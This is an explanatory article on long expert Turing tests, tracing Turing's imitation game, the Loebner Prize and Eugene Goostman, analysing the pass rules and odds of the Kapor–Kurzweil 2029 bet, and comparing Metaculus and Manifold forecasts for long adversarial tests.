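# Long expert Turing tests as evidence of general machine capability

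## What is a long expert Turing test, and why was it proposed?

A Turing test is a text conversation in which a person, the interrogator, tries to tell a machine from a human being. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 and called it the imitation game. Many later organisers kept the conversations to about five minutes. In a long expert Turing test, skilled interrogators spend hours or days trying to expose the machine. The best-known rules for one come from a 2002 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on whether a machine would pass by 2029.

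Supporters of the long test treat a pass as evidence of general capability, meaning competence across most kinds of intellectual task, including tasks nobody prepared the machine for. Kurzweil has said that, with the right rules, the test is the right way to assess whether a machine has human-level intelligence. His claim depends heavily on which rules are used, and Turing specified very few.

### Turing's game and his forecast

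Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a parlour game for three people. An interrogator, sitting apart from a man and a woman, sends them questions and must decide from their typewritten answers which of them is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

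Typed answers hide the voice and the body, so the interrogator can identify the machine only from the content of its replies. Turing also thought question and answer "suitable for introducing almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined machine declines to write the sonnet, gives a checkmating move, and after about 30 seconds gives a total that is wrong by a hundred, the kind of mistake a person makes.

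Later in the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Blind guessing is right half the time, so interrogators would still identify such a machine more often than not, but it would pass for human in at least 30 per cent of games. Later organisers turned Turing's prediction of 30 per cent into a pass mark.

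Some later accounts of the test set stricter pass marks. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of the paper, reads the man-woman game as part of the scoring, so the machine has to cause as many errors as the man did. The computer scientist Shieber (2004), introducing a collection on the test, has the interrogator repeat the exercise many times, and the machine passes if the interrogator does no better than chance. Turing seems to have recognized the gap between the easy version and the hard one. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

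### What Turing left open

Turing's forecast mentions five minutes, but readers disagree about whether he meant it as a rule. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) treats it as the length he suggested. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) says he made no concrete recommendation, calls five minutes too short, and proposes either 30 minutes or a conversation that runs until the players are certain. Shieber's summary specifies only an "indeterminate but appropriately lengthy interaction".

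Turing was clearer about the interrogator's skill, and he preferred non-experts. In his 1950 paper he wrote of an average interrogator. In the 1952 broadcast, quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), he wanted a jury "who should not be expert about machines". *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) observes that this makes the test somewhat easier for the machine. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives two reasons for the choice: Turing expected experts to explain intelligence away once they could predict how a machine behaved, and he wanted a pass to mark a change in ordinary opinion.

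The first of these reasons is a fair worry about expert interrogators, but it weakens when some of the candidates are human, because an expert who is too ready to see a machine will misjudge humans too. The second has little bearing on a test meant to measure what the machine can do. The case for using experts has to rest on the quality of the evidence they produce, since it can't rest on fidelity to Turing.

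The human foils, also called confederates or witnesses, are the real people among the candidates. Turing said almost nothing about who they should be, beyond remarking that the woman in his game would probably do best to answer truthfully. But the choice of foils matters, because the machine's score depends on how human they seem.

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one unknown candidate and says "human" or "machine". *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) describes a version in which each jury judges many times and the candidate is sometimes a real man. Without those real men, the jurors could answer "machine" every time and never be wrong. A machine's score also means little unless we know how often interrogators accept real people as human. A machine accepted half the time has done nearly as well as a person if interrogators accept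 60 per cent of real people, but badly if they accept 95 per cent.

In a three-party test, the form Turing proposed in 1950, the interrogator questions a machine and a human and decides which is the human. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the interrogator cannot tell them apart. The forced choice removes the problem of the over-suspicious interrogator, who must still call one of the two human. But the machine can also pass because the human it is compared with is unconvincing.

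### How the short test lost credit

The trouble began with ELIZA, a program that was not designed for general ability. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1964 and 1965, modelling it on a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements back into questions. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) describes how ELIZA picked key words out of what the user typed and fitted them into stock phrases. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it asked whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy. When nothing matched, it used a phrase like "Please go on". Many users believed they were having a real exchange. Some asked to be left alone with it, occasionally for hours, even after Weizenbaum had told them what it was.

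Weizenbaum described the experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves argues that Weizenbaum had changed the question from whether a machine could learn to converse to how easily people are misled. On this account, Turing's test excludes any machine built specifically to pass it. Gonçalves cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that the machine arrived at a structure fixed in advance. The historical case is persuasive, but the exclusion is hard to enforce because an interrogator sees only the replies and cannot know what the builders intended.

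The Loebner Prize, an annual contest founded by the businessman Hugh Loebner, brought ELIZA's methods into public competition. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The prize committee knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so it limited each one to a single topic and told the judges to use no "trickery or guile". It chose judges without special expertise in computer science. Each judge was supposed to have about fifteen minutes with each candidate, but equipment failures and press deadlines cut this to about seven.

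Ten judges evaluated six programs and two humans. Five judges rated the winning program as human, and the judges made eight such mistakes across all six programs. Three judges mistook one of the humans, a Shakespeare enthusiast named Cynthia Clay, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so any non sequitur could count as whimsy. Shieber asked Weintraub afterwards how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it word for word later, and asking the same question several times. The rules forbade both. Shieber reports that computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people, so the contest had excluded both the questions and the judges that would have exposed the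 programs.

After the first few years the organisers dropped the fixed topics, but the conversations did not get longer. In the three-party test of 2009, in which Christian took part as a human foil, each judge typed for five minutes with each of two candidates, then had ten minutes to decide. The judges included a psychologist, a linguist and a computer scientist. The year before, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?*, the best program had fooled 3 of 12 judges, one short of the 30 per cent mark. The human foils had helped it by being dull. Christian found their side of the 2008 transcripts so dull that he could see why one judge felt sorry for the people behind the screen, supposing they must be bored with talking about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says that unsubtle questioning easily exposed the contest's earlier entrants.

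In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Some accounts, including OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, still repeat the claim. Kurzweil called the announcement premature, even though a pass would have won him his bet with Kapor. He argued that posing as a child who spoke English as a second language gave the program an excuse for any gap in knowledge, and that five minutes gave naive judges little chance to see past it. When he questioned the program himself, it could not give the number of marbles in a bowl that held two after two more were added. It also kept replying that he had not told it where he lived, although he had just described the place several times.

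His objection to the persona is the weaker part of his case. In 1952 Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", and Proudfoot, who also denies that Goostman passed, thinks that would include posing as a foreigner. The marbles and the forgotten answers are better evidence, because they show how easy it was to expose the program once somebody tried.

### Dennett's argument about probing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the general point in 1985, in an essay called *Can Machines Think?* Firschein (1986) reported in *Turing Tests*, a summary for an early internet mailing list, that Dennett felt people had misunderstood and misused the test. Dennett compared it with a quick way of recognising a great city, such as checking whether the place has a symphony orchestra and a Rembrandt on show. Neither makes a city great, but a place that has both will normally have a great deal else, so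 the check works. It stops working when a small town learns what is on the list and acquires only those things.

Conversation is the same sort of check. A machine's ability to discuss a sonnet matters as evidence of broader abilities. The ordinary way to discuss sonnets well, along with whatever else an interrogator may raise, is to have wide knowledge and be able to reason with it. This inference holds only if the builders could not foresee the questions. Dennett therefore objected to "tacit restrictions on the lines of questioning of the judges" (quoted by Shieber), which he blamed for drastic overestimates of what existing programs could do. Six years later, he headed the Loebner committee that banned trickery and guile.

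Dennett's argument doesn't specify how long the test should be, but it gives a reason to want a longer one. In the 1991 exchanges that Shieber reproduces, the winning program took between one and one and a half minutes to answer each message. Seven minutes at that pace allows five or six replies, which a builder can get through with stock phrases and some luck. Getting through several hundred is harder if the interrogator follows up weak answers and returns to earlier ones, and knowing which answers to press takes skill. If a conversation is treated as a sample of what a machine can do, more time makes the sample larger and a better interrogator makes it more demanding.

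### Three changes that usually come together

Proposals for tougher tests change how long the test lasts, how expert the interrogators are and how motivated they are, often all at once. The older cases suggest that no single change is enough, but most of those cases are anecdotes, and nobody designed them to separate the effects of the three changes.

ELIZA's users had hours to talk to it but were still fooled, because they weren't trying to catch it out. In 1989 a stranger in Iowa spent almost an hour and a half arguing online with a program called MGonz, which mostly replied with insults. Christian explains this using the chatbot author Richard Wallace's idea that much casual talk is "stateless", meaning that each reply depends only on the message before it. Such a conversation can go on indefinitely without becoming any harder for the machine. Even Robert Epstein, the psychologist who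 helped to found the Loebner Prize, corresponded with a chatbot for four months before he realised what it was, because despite his expertise he had no reason to be suspicious.

Expert judges can also fail because they have the wrong kind of expertise or cannot ask questions. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues gave other psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with real patients and with PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at picking out the program. They knew paranoia well, but they were reading finished transcripts and could not ask their own questions.

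Motivation is the easiest of the three to change. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes a set-up that adds a preliminary quiz and bonus payments. A test is adversarial if its interrogators know they are supposed to expose a machine and have a reason to try, and such a test can be short. Other proposals mainly change the length of the test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) found that interrogators took longer than five minutes on average to decide, and recommends planning for about 44 minutes a trial. If a test lengthens the conversation, recruits experts and pays them to win, and its result differs from that of the five-minute version, there is no way to tell from the result which change caused the difference.

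*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports that current systems have passed the standard short test with lay interrogators, so that test no longer settles much. Passing a test with hours of questioning by motivated experts might show sustained competence, if the only practical way to get through so many unforeseen questions is to have the abilities they call for. But Turing's rules say that the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", and in a conversation the interrogator supplies each next step. A pass could therefore leave autonomy untested, meaning whether the machine can carry out a task over time without prompting. Reliability, meaning how rarely a system fails over many uses, is also a separate matter, because even a long test consists of a handful of conversations and a system in public use may hold millions.

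## What do the Kapor–Kurzweil terms require?

Kapor and Kurzweil placed their wager with Long Bets, a public registry that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly launched in 2002 to make forecasters stake money on their claims. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) presented the first bets to readers of Wired magazine, where Kelly was an editor. Under the registry's general terms, the odds are always even, there are no partial wins, and the proceeds go to a charity the winner chooses. The registry invests the stakes until the bet ends and keeps half of the growth for its running costs.

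In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Baer and colleagues gave the figure as $10,000, probably counting only one man's half. Kapor bases his case on the machine's lack of a body and a human life, and Kurzweil bases his on the belief that only human-level intelligence could get through "a properly designed Turing test". So the two men needed to agree on a test design about 27 years before the deadline, without knowing what kind of machine would take the test.

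### The committee

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules, which Kurzweil published on 9 April 2002 after consulting Kapor. They are a framework, and a three-person committee has to fill in the details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their delegates, take two of the seats and choose a third member, who is supposed to hold a "middle ground" position. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, appoints the third member. It also appoints a substitute for either man if he is unavailable and has not named a delegate. A substitute should represent the man's views as set out in his 2002 essay.

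The committee chooses the equipment, writes the instructions for all participants and decides how to verify that the session is conducted honestly. Its main task is to prevent cheating. It also picks the human foils and the interrogators, whom the rules call judges.

Kurzweil, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session at any time before the deadline, and whoever calls it chooses the computer. If Kurzweil or another committee member wants an early session, they must also find the money for it. The foundation can refuse to hold more than two sessions before a final one in 2029 if more would be too burdensome.

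Kapor and Kurzweil can amend the rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either of them is unavailable. They may change a rule only if it proves inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or at odds with Turing's aim, which the rules describe as determining human-level intelligence in a machine. These broad grounds matter because several of the rules look doubtful after two decades.

### The interviews

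A session consists of at least three trials. In each trial, three interrogators question four candidates, one computer and three human foils. Each interrogator spends two hours with each candidate, for a total of eight hours per interrogator and 24 hours per trial. They communicate only by text, in the style of 2001 instant messaging, without voice or video.

The figure of 24 hours per trial makes the test sound harder for the machine than it is, because three quarters of that time goes to the foils. The machine has three interviews per trial, totaling six hours, and nine over three trials, totaling 18 hours out of 72. No interview lasts longer than two hours.

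Two hours is still far more than earlier contests allowed. A two-hour interview has room for 80 to 120 replies at the pace of the program that won the first Loebner Prize in 1991, compared with five or six in that contest. An interrogator can also return to an early answer an hour later.

Each interrogator starts out knowing nothing about the candidate. The rules do not specify whether the three interrogators may compare notes before they vote. If they may not, the machine could give each of them a different childhood and job, and nobody would notice the contradiction. The rules also do not specify whether an interview can be spread over several days, or whether the same interrogators serve in all three trials. Interrogators who stayed on would already have questioned the machine for two hours and might recognise its manner, which would make the later trials harder to pass.

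### Invented lives and unaided humans

The terms allow every candidate to lie. The machine could not take part if they didn't, since an honest answer about where it grew up would reveal that it is a machine. In the essay printed beside Kapor's, Kurzweil argued that the machine still has the harder job, because it has to invent a coherent life story while the human foils can draw on their own lives. He thought most people could not invent one convincingly.

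Kurzweil objected to Eugene Goostman's persona in 2014, but his own rules allow fictional histories and place no limit on them. A computer entered for the bet could claim to be a child, a recluse or somebody writing in a third language, unless the committee's detailed procedures forbid it. Two hours of questions would test such a persona harder than five minutes did, but the persona would still limit what an interrogator could fairly expect the candidate to know.

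The rules define a human as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced. The definition rules out implants and external aids that enhance intelligence, as well as genetic enhancement beyond the level of 2001. It applies to the committee, the interrogators and the foils. Today the ban on external aids matters more than the ban on implants, because it would stop interrogators from running replies through detection software or asking a chatbot for good questions, and stop foils from looking anything up.

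Read literally, the definition might disqualify anyone whose thinking has ever been improved by a computer, which would exclude almost everyone. A committee would presumably take it to rule out machine assistance only during the test. The computer may use any technology except a human being or biological neurons, so no person can help it behind the scenes. But nothing in the general rules prevents it from searching the web while a foil has to rely on memory. That could hurt the machine as easily as help it, since a candidate who knows too much looks suspicious, as Cynthia Clay did at the first Loebner contest.

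### Nothing in the rules requires experts

The rules of the bet do not require the interrogators to be experts, despite its reputation as a test by experts. The committee appoints three humans as interrogators "using its best judgment". The only stated restriction on the match is that the interrogators must not know the foils, personally or by reputation. The rules provide no payment or prize to interrogators for being right, and the committee decides what instructions to give them.

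Both men assumed a stricter test than the procedure sets out when they argued their cases. Kurzweil made his claim about human-level intelligence conditional on a competent interrogator. Kapor had in mind an adversarial test, with "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Neither phrase appears in the procedure.

The committee should follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can on matters the general rules do not cover. The paper refers to an average interrogator, which weighs against choosing experts. Kurzweil's delegate could cite it in favour of lay people, and Kapor's delegate could answer that untrained interrogators would defeat the purpose of determining human-level intelligence. The third member might well have to decide. Whether a pass in 2029 would count as a pass before experts therefore depends on which interrogators the committee appoints, and it has yet to appoint them.

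### The two pass conditions

After the interviews, each interrogator gives each of the four candidates a verdict of "human" or "machine", then ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet one condition on the verdicts and another on the ranks.

To meet the verdict condition, the computer must convince at least two of the three interrogators that it is human. A machine that passed for human 30 per cent of the time, as Turing forecast in 1950, would meet this condition in about 22 per cent of trials if the interrogators judged independently.

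The rank condition requires the computer's median rank to equal or exceed the median ranks of two of the three foils. A candidate's median rank is the middle one of the three ranks it receives, so a single very high or very low rank has little effect. The computer meets this condition in the following invented example.

| | Computer | Foil A | Foil B | Foil C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
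| Interrogator 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Interrogator 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Median rank | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Interrogator 2 identified the computer and ranked it least human. Interrogators 1 and 3 ranked it second most human and Foil C least human. The computer's median rank of 3 equals Foil B's and is higher than Foil C's, so it meets the rank condition. If interrogators 1 and 3 also judged it to be human, it passes the trial.

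Each condition corrects a weakness in the other. If only the verdicts counted, three trusting interrogators might accept every candidate. Ranking makes them compare the candidates, so a machine that all three call human still fails if all three place it third out of four. The verdict condition prevents a machine from passing because two of the foils were dull, even though every interrogator was sure it was a machine. The combination is more careful than anything the Loebner Prize used.

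### Why a perfect imitator often fails

The rank condition has a flaw when the machine is very good. The interrogators must rank all four candidates even if none of them can distinguish the computer's conversation from a foil's. In that case, the computer's place in each ranking is a matter of luck.

Each interrogator then has a 1/2 chance of ranking the computer in the upper half (3 or 4), and the chance that at least two of the three do so is also 1/2. If they do, the computer is certain to meet the condition, because its median rank is at least 3 and at most one foil can have a median rank of 4.

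The machine can also pass when only one interrogator places it in the upper half, which happens with probability 3/8. The other two must not both have ranked it last (probability 3/4), and the foils' ranks must leave only one foil with a higher median (probability 2/9). Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/16. The total is 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, or about 56 per cent.

A flawless imitator would miss the rank condition in 7 trials out of 16. A real person in the computer's place would do no better if they were exactly as convincing as the foils.

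If each interrogator calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, adding the verdict condition leaves a perfect imitator's chance of passing the whole trial at 9/16. A computer would fail on verdicts only if at least two interrogators ranked it last, and its median rank would then be 1, below all three foils, so it would fail the rank condition too. More suspicious interrogators would lower the chance of passing. Seven of the ten judges in 1991 accepted Clay as human. If interrogators accepted a perfect imitator at that rate, it would meet the verdict condition in about 78 per cent of trials, and would still have to meet the rank condition in the same trial.

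The condition in effect requires the computer to come first or second among four, so a machine exactly as good as the foils would meet it only about half the time. More interrogators or longer interviews would help to expose a machine slightly worse than the foils, but they would not improve the chances of an equally good one. A test meant to accept equality would need some tolerance, such as requiring only that the machine not do clearly worse than the foils. Kapor and Kurzweil could make such a change on the ground that the present rule is unfair, although Kapor would have little reason to agree to it.

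### How the trials combine

Requiring at least three trials could make up for bad luck in any one of them, but the published rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. The wording suggests that one is enough, because both conditions for passing apply to a single set of three interrogators, and Kurzweil wins if a computer "passes the Turing Test, as described above". A committee could still decide that the computer must pass most or all of the trials.

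The choice greatly affects the chance of meeting the rank condition, as the table below shows for a session of three independent trials. The table compares a perfect imitator with a detectable machine. Each interrogator ranks the detectable machine last half the time, twice as often as expected by chance, and otherwise places it at random among the three higher ranks. If the foils are equally convincing, this machine meets the rank condition in about 30 per cent of single trials.

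| Trials the computer must pass | Perfect imitator | Detectable machine |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% | 66% |
| At least two of three | 59% | 22% |
| All three | 18% | 3% |

If one pass is enough, the perfect imitator nearly always succeeds, but a machine that interrogators pick out twice as often as they should also succeeds in two sessions out of three. Requiring three passes excludes that weaker machine but also rejects the perfect imitator more than four times in five. Requiring two passes out of three is the most reasonable of these rules, but it still rejects the perfect imitator in about 41 per cent of sessions. Three interrogators and four candidates do not produce enough data to distinguish the two machines well.

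These figures depend on the trials being independent, and they would not be if the same interrogators took part in every trial. An interrogator who identified the machine in the first trial would probably do so again, while one who had come to like it might keep being fooled.

Repeated sessions also raise a machine's odds, because a failed session does not end the bet and Kurzweil needs only one success before the end of 2029. With two early sessions and a final one, each requiring two passes in three, the perfect imitator would have about a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the detectable machine about a 52 per cent chance. A backer who can pay for several sessions could therefore give a mediocre machine a fair chance of winning.

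The full record of verdicts and ranks would therefore be better evidence about a machine than a pass or failure alone. In the same trial, two judges could rank the machine last and the third could rank it first. An outsider would learn more about how close the contest was from those ranks than from the result.

### Where the bet stands

The bet is still open. Kapor's page at Long Bets shows no outcome, and no session appears to have taken place under the rules. When Kurzweil reposted the rules on his website in July 2020, he did not change the terms.

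The bet came closest to a public dispute in 2014, after the announcement about Eugene Goostman. The Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether that test had been rigorous enough to settle the bet, and Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil also dismissed the announcement and expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass.

Kurzweil has kept to his date since then. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil*, an online collection of his statements, he said that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2029. In a podcast interview the same month, Intelligent Machines' *A Liter of Computronium* (2025), he defined this as matching an expert in every field at once and said he believed progress was on track for his date. The Argentine newspaper La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice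 que en 2029 los humanos* reported in 2026 that he still gives 2029 for passing the Turing test and thinks the date may prove conservative. He did not mention the wager on any of these occasions, and Kapor does not seem to have commented on it publicly in 2025 or 2026.

Kurzweil's current definition of general intelligence requires more than his bet does. A computer that imitated one ordinary person well enough could win the bet for him without being an expert in anything. A computer with professional knowledge of every subject might even have to hide it, because that knowledge would give an interrogator good reason to call it a machine.

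Successes in shorter tests, including those by language models in 2025, do not count towards the wager. The Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* will resolve only when the Long Now Foundation names the winner, and its terms exclude every other Turing test. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), has a resolution date of 1 January 2030.

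The Long Now Foundation also makes any final decision on the result. According to its *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020), the foundation adjudicates a bet after its end date and then donates the proceeds to the winner's charity. Under the general terms that Baer and colleagues printed, it adjudicates only if the two bettors disagree about the outcome.

Under Kurzweil's rules, Kapor wins unless a computer has passed the test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil therefore needs both a capable machine and a test session by then, and someone still has to convene the committee, recruit the interrogators and foils, and arrange at least 72 hours of interviews.

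## What do other long-test definitions require, and what do forecasters expect?

The bet leaves the choice of interrogators to a committee. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is much stricter about who takes part. It is a question on Metaculus, which combines the public's estimates of future events into a community forecast. Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the site's question on the bet, wrote this one as a more thorough definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) than an earlier Metaculus question had given.

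### Long, informed and adversarial

Barnett defines each adjective in the title. A test is long if the machine communicates with the interrogators for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if every interrogator and every foil has an expert's understanding of current AI systems and how they fail. It is adversarial if the interrogators do their best to unmask the machine and the foils do their best to show that they are human. The interrogators and foils therefore share the goal of keeping the machine from passing.

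Expert foils may matter as much as expert interrogators. The foils in the 2008 Loebner contest talked about the weather, but a foil who knows where current systems go wrong can give answers that would be hard for a machine to produce.

Barnett's definition has a looser time requirement than the bet, which gives each interrogator two hours with the machine. The definition counts the time the machine spends with "judges", in the plural, so a two-hour session shared by three interrogators could qualify, even though each would have only about 40 minutes. Metaculus's administrators could still reject such a test as badly designed.

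The test can use any format or medium, provided the participants can communicate in natural language. The question resolves on the date somebody publishes a credible document reporting a pass. The administrators will try to exclude tests that involved cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. Any competent research group could therefore run a qualifying test, while the bet requires a session under its own committee.

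### A low pass mark

The machine passes if at least half of the interrogators rate it more human than at least 20 per cent of the foils, which is one person when there are five foils. Suppose four interrogators each rank the six candidates from most to least human, and two place the machine fifth while the other two place it last. The machine passes even though all four put it in the bottom two, because half of them rated one foil less human. Barnett gives an equivalent example, in which a machine with five foils passes if at least half of the interrogators name a human as their best guess for the impostor.

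One weak foil can therefore decide the result, even if every interrogator ranks the other four foils above the machine. Choosing foils who know AI well should make this less likely.

The low mark avoids the main fault of the bet's rank condition, which is that a perfect imitator meets it only about 56 per cent of the time. If nobody can tell the machine from five foils, each interrogator has a 5/6 chance of ranking it above last place. At least two of the three interrogators must do so, which has a probability of 25/27, or about 93 per cent. But a much weaker machine still passes half the time if each interrogator has an even chance of ranking it last, which is three times the rate expected from guessing.

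Barnett does not specify the number of foils, which affects the test's difficulty. With one foil, the machine has to beat that person in the judgement of at least half the interrogators, so a perfect imitator facing three interrogators passes 50 per cent of the time. With six foils, it has to beat two of them, because one of six is less than the required 20 per cent, and its chance of passing is about 80 per cent. The test is easiest for the machine with five foils, so an organiser who wanted it to pass would choose that number.

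### The three sets of rules compared

Another Metaculus question asks when the first general AI system will appear, and one of its conditions is a two-hour Turing test. Under the criteria reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, participants can send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app. An interrogator could ask for a voice message or a photograph, which the bet's text-only rules forbid.

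| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Metaculus long test | Test within the general AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each interrogator | At least two consecutive hours with the interrogators | Two hours |
| Medium | Text | Any that allows natural language | Text, images and audio files |
| Interrogators | Three, with no required expertise | Experts on current AI; no set number | No required expertise or set number |
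| Foils | Three strangers to the interrogators | Experts on current AI; no set number | No stated requirements |
| Instructions | Left to the committee | All humans do their best to defeat the machine | Ask difficult questions that favour humans, and unmask the machine |
| Pass rule | Two of three verdicts of "human", and a median rank at least equal to those of two foils | Half the interrogators rate the machine above a fifth of the foils | No stated fraction |
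| Other abilities | None | None | Robotics, exam questions and more |

The general AI question requires a system that can "reliably" pass, but a single demonstration is enough if the administrators consider the test well designed. One session cannot show that a system would pass again, so "reliably" adds little to the requirement.

Of the three tests, the Metaculus long test has the most demanding interrogators and the most lenient scoring rule. The question would resolve the same way whether the experts ranked a machine second or fifth out of six, although second place would be strong evidence that it can imitate people and fifth place would be very little.

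### Odds and dates

In October 2025 the combined forecast of 525 Metaculus forecasters gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030. For the long test, 175 Metaculus forecasters had a median date of 10 May 2029, meaning they thought a pass as likely before that day as after it. They put a quarter of the probability before 9 November 2026 and another quarter after October 2033.

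In February 2025, Metaculus's median forecast for a pass on the long test was 4 December 2028. That date then moved later by about five months, in a year when language models passed the short test. Forecasters apparently did not take five-minute results as a sign that a two-hour pass was close. Part of the shift may reflect months going by without anyone holding a long test.

The forecasts for the bet and the long test are hard to reconcile. The long test has a median forecast of May 2029, with a quarter of the probability after October 2033, which implies a chance of only a little over one half by the end of 2029. The forecast for the bet is 85 per cent. The long test's requirement for expert interrogators could explain some of the gap, but the bet has a stricter pass mark and needs a formal session before the deadline, both of which should lower its probability. The two questions had different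 forecasters, and nobody has to keep the answers consistent.

Manifold traders' estimates have been closer to the lower figure. In November 2025, two markets on the bet were at 52 and 55 per cent, according to the list of related markets beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The first was at 54 per cent in June 2026, with 985 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists markets set up by the same trader.

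The lower figure is easier to defend because someone has to enter a machine that will pose as a person for hours. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules. Another thought the most likely way to settle the matter was for one of the two men to concede without a test.

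The median forecast for the general AI question moved about two years earlier between July and autumn 2026. It was September 2032 in March, according to Longterm Wiki, February 2033 in June, according to Metaculus, and October 2032 in July. By the autumn, the median among about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance of a date before late March 2028. The October 2025 forecasts for the bet and the long test came before this shift, so the same forecasters may now think an early pass more likely.

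### Why the general AI question has a later date

In July 2026 the median forecast for a general AI system was more than three years later than the last known median for the long test. The comparison is rough because the forecasts were made nine months apart, but the extra conditions for a general AI system are a good reason to expect a gap. Among other things, a single unified system must pass the two-hour test, average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions across many subjects, and, when connected to suitable robotic hardware, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

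The question resolves only when a system has met all of these conditions. If the conversation and the model car each had a 50 per cent chance by 2030, and were independent, the chance of both would be 25 per cent. They are not independent, because progress in AI would probably help with both. Even so, the chance of meeting all the conditions cannot exceed the chance of meeting the hardest one.

Forecasters gave similar reasons in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts. One question asked for the date of the first "advanced AI" that could meet four conditions:

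- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test;
- answer questions well across diverse fields;
- solve interview-level programming problems;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports a median of 2060 among the superforecasters who answered and 2046 among the experts.

Several teams thought that individual conditions might be met early but that meeting all four would take much longer. One pointed out that probably nobody was trying to build a system with exactly these four abilities. The conditions might not be met until a far more capable system could satisfy them as a by-product, and even then its makers might not bother to test it on an old Atari game. Such delays would be little evidence of what machines can do. Forecasters may give a late date for a combined question because they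 doubt the technology, or only because they doubt anyone will run all the tests.

Those forecasts are also old, since the participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Hadshar, the Metaculus median for strong AGI was then 2040, about ten years later than the autumn 2026 median for a general AI system.

Metaculus also has a separate question on "weakly general" AI, with four criteria that include a Turing test equivalent to the Loebner Prize's silver award. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers this the most difficult of the four because it is the only adversarial one, meaning that an opponent looks for the system's weaknesses and changes the questions accordingly. In autumn 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for this weaker question was 3 September 2027, about three years before the median for the general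 AI system.

### The test as a stand-in for AGI

Barnett treats a long test as a definition of AGI for a reason close to Dennett's argument about probing. In an explanation reproduced on Manifold, he says such tests should be extremely difficult to pass without wide knowledge of the world, mastery of language, common sense and reasoning at least as good as a human's. He also lists "a high level of skill at deception", which the test requires but which has little to do with general capability.

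The forecasting group Samotsvety also defined AGI by a Turing test when the research institute Epoch asked it to update its AGI forecasts. Samotsvety (2023) took AGI to arrive when somebody develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a strong human foil. The foil has to answer knowledge questions better than 95 per cent of the population and can consult experts on various topics, so wide knowledge would no longer identify the machine. The pass mark is a little higher than Barnett's, because at least half the interrogators must rate the machine above a third of the foils, which means two people if there are five foils.

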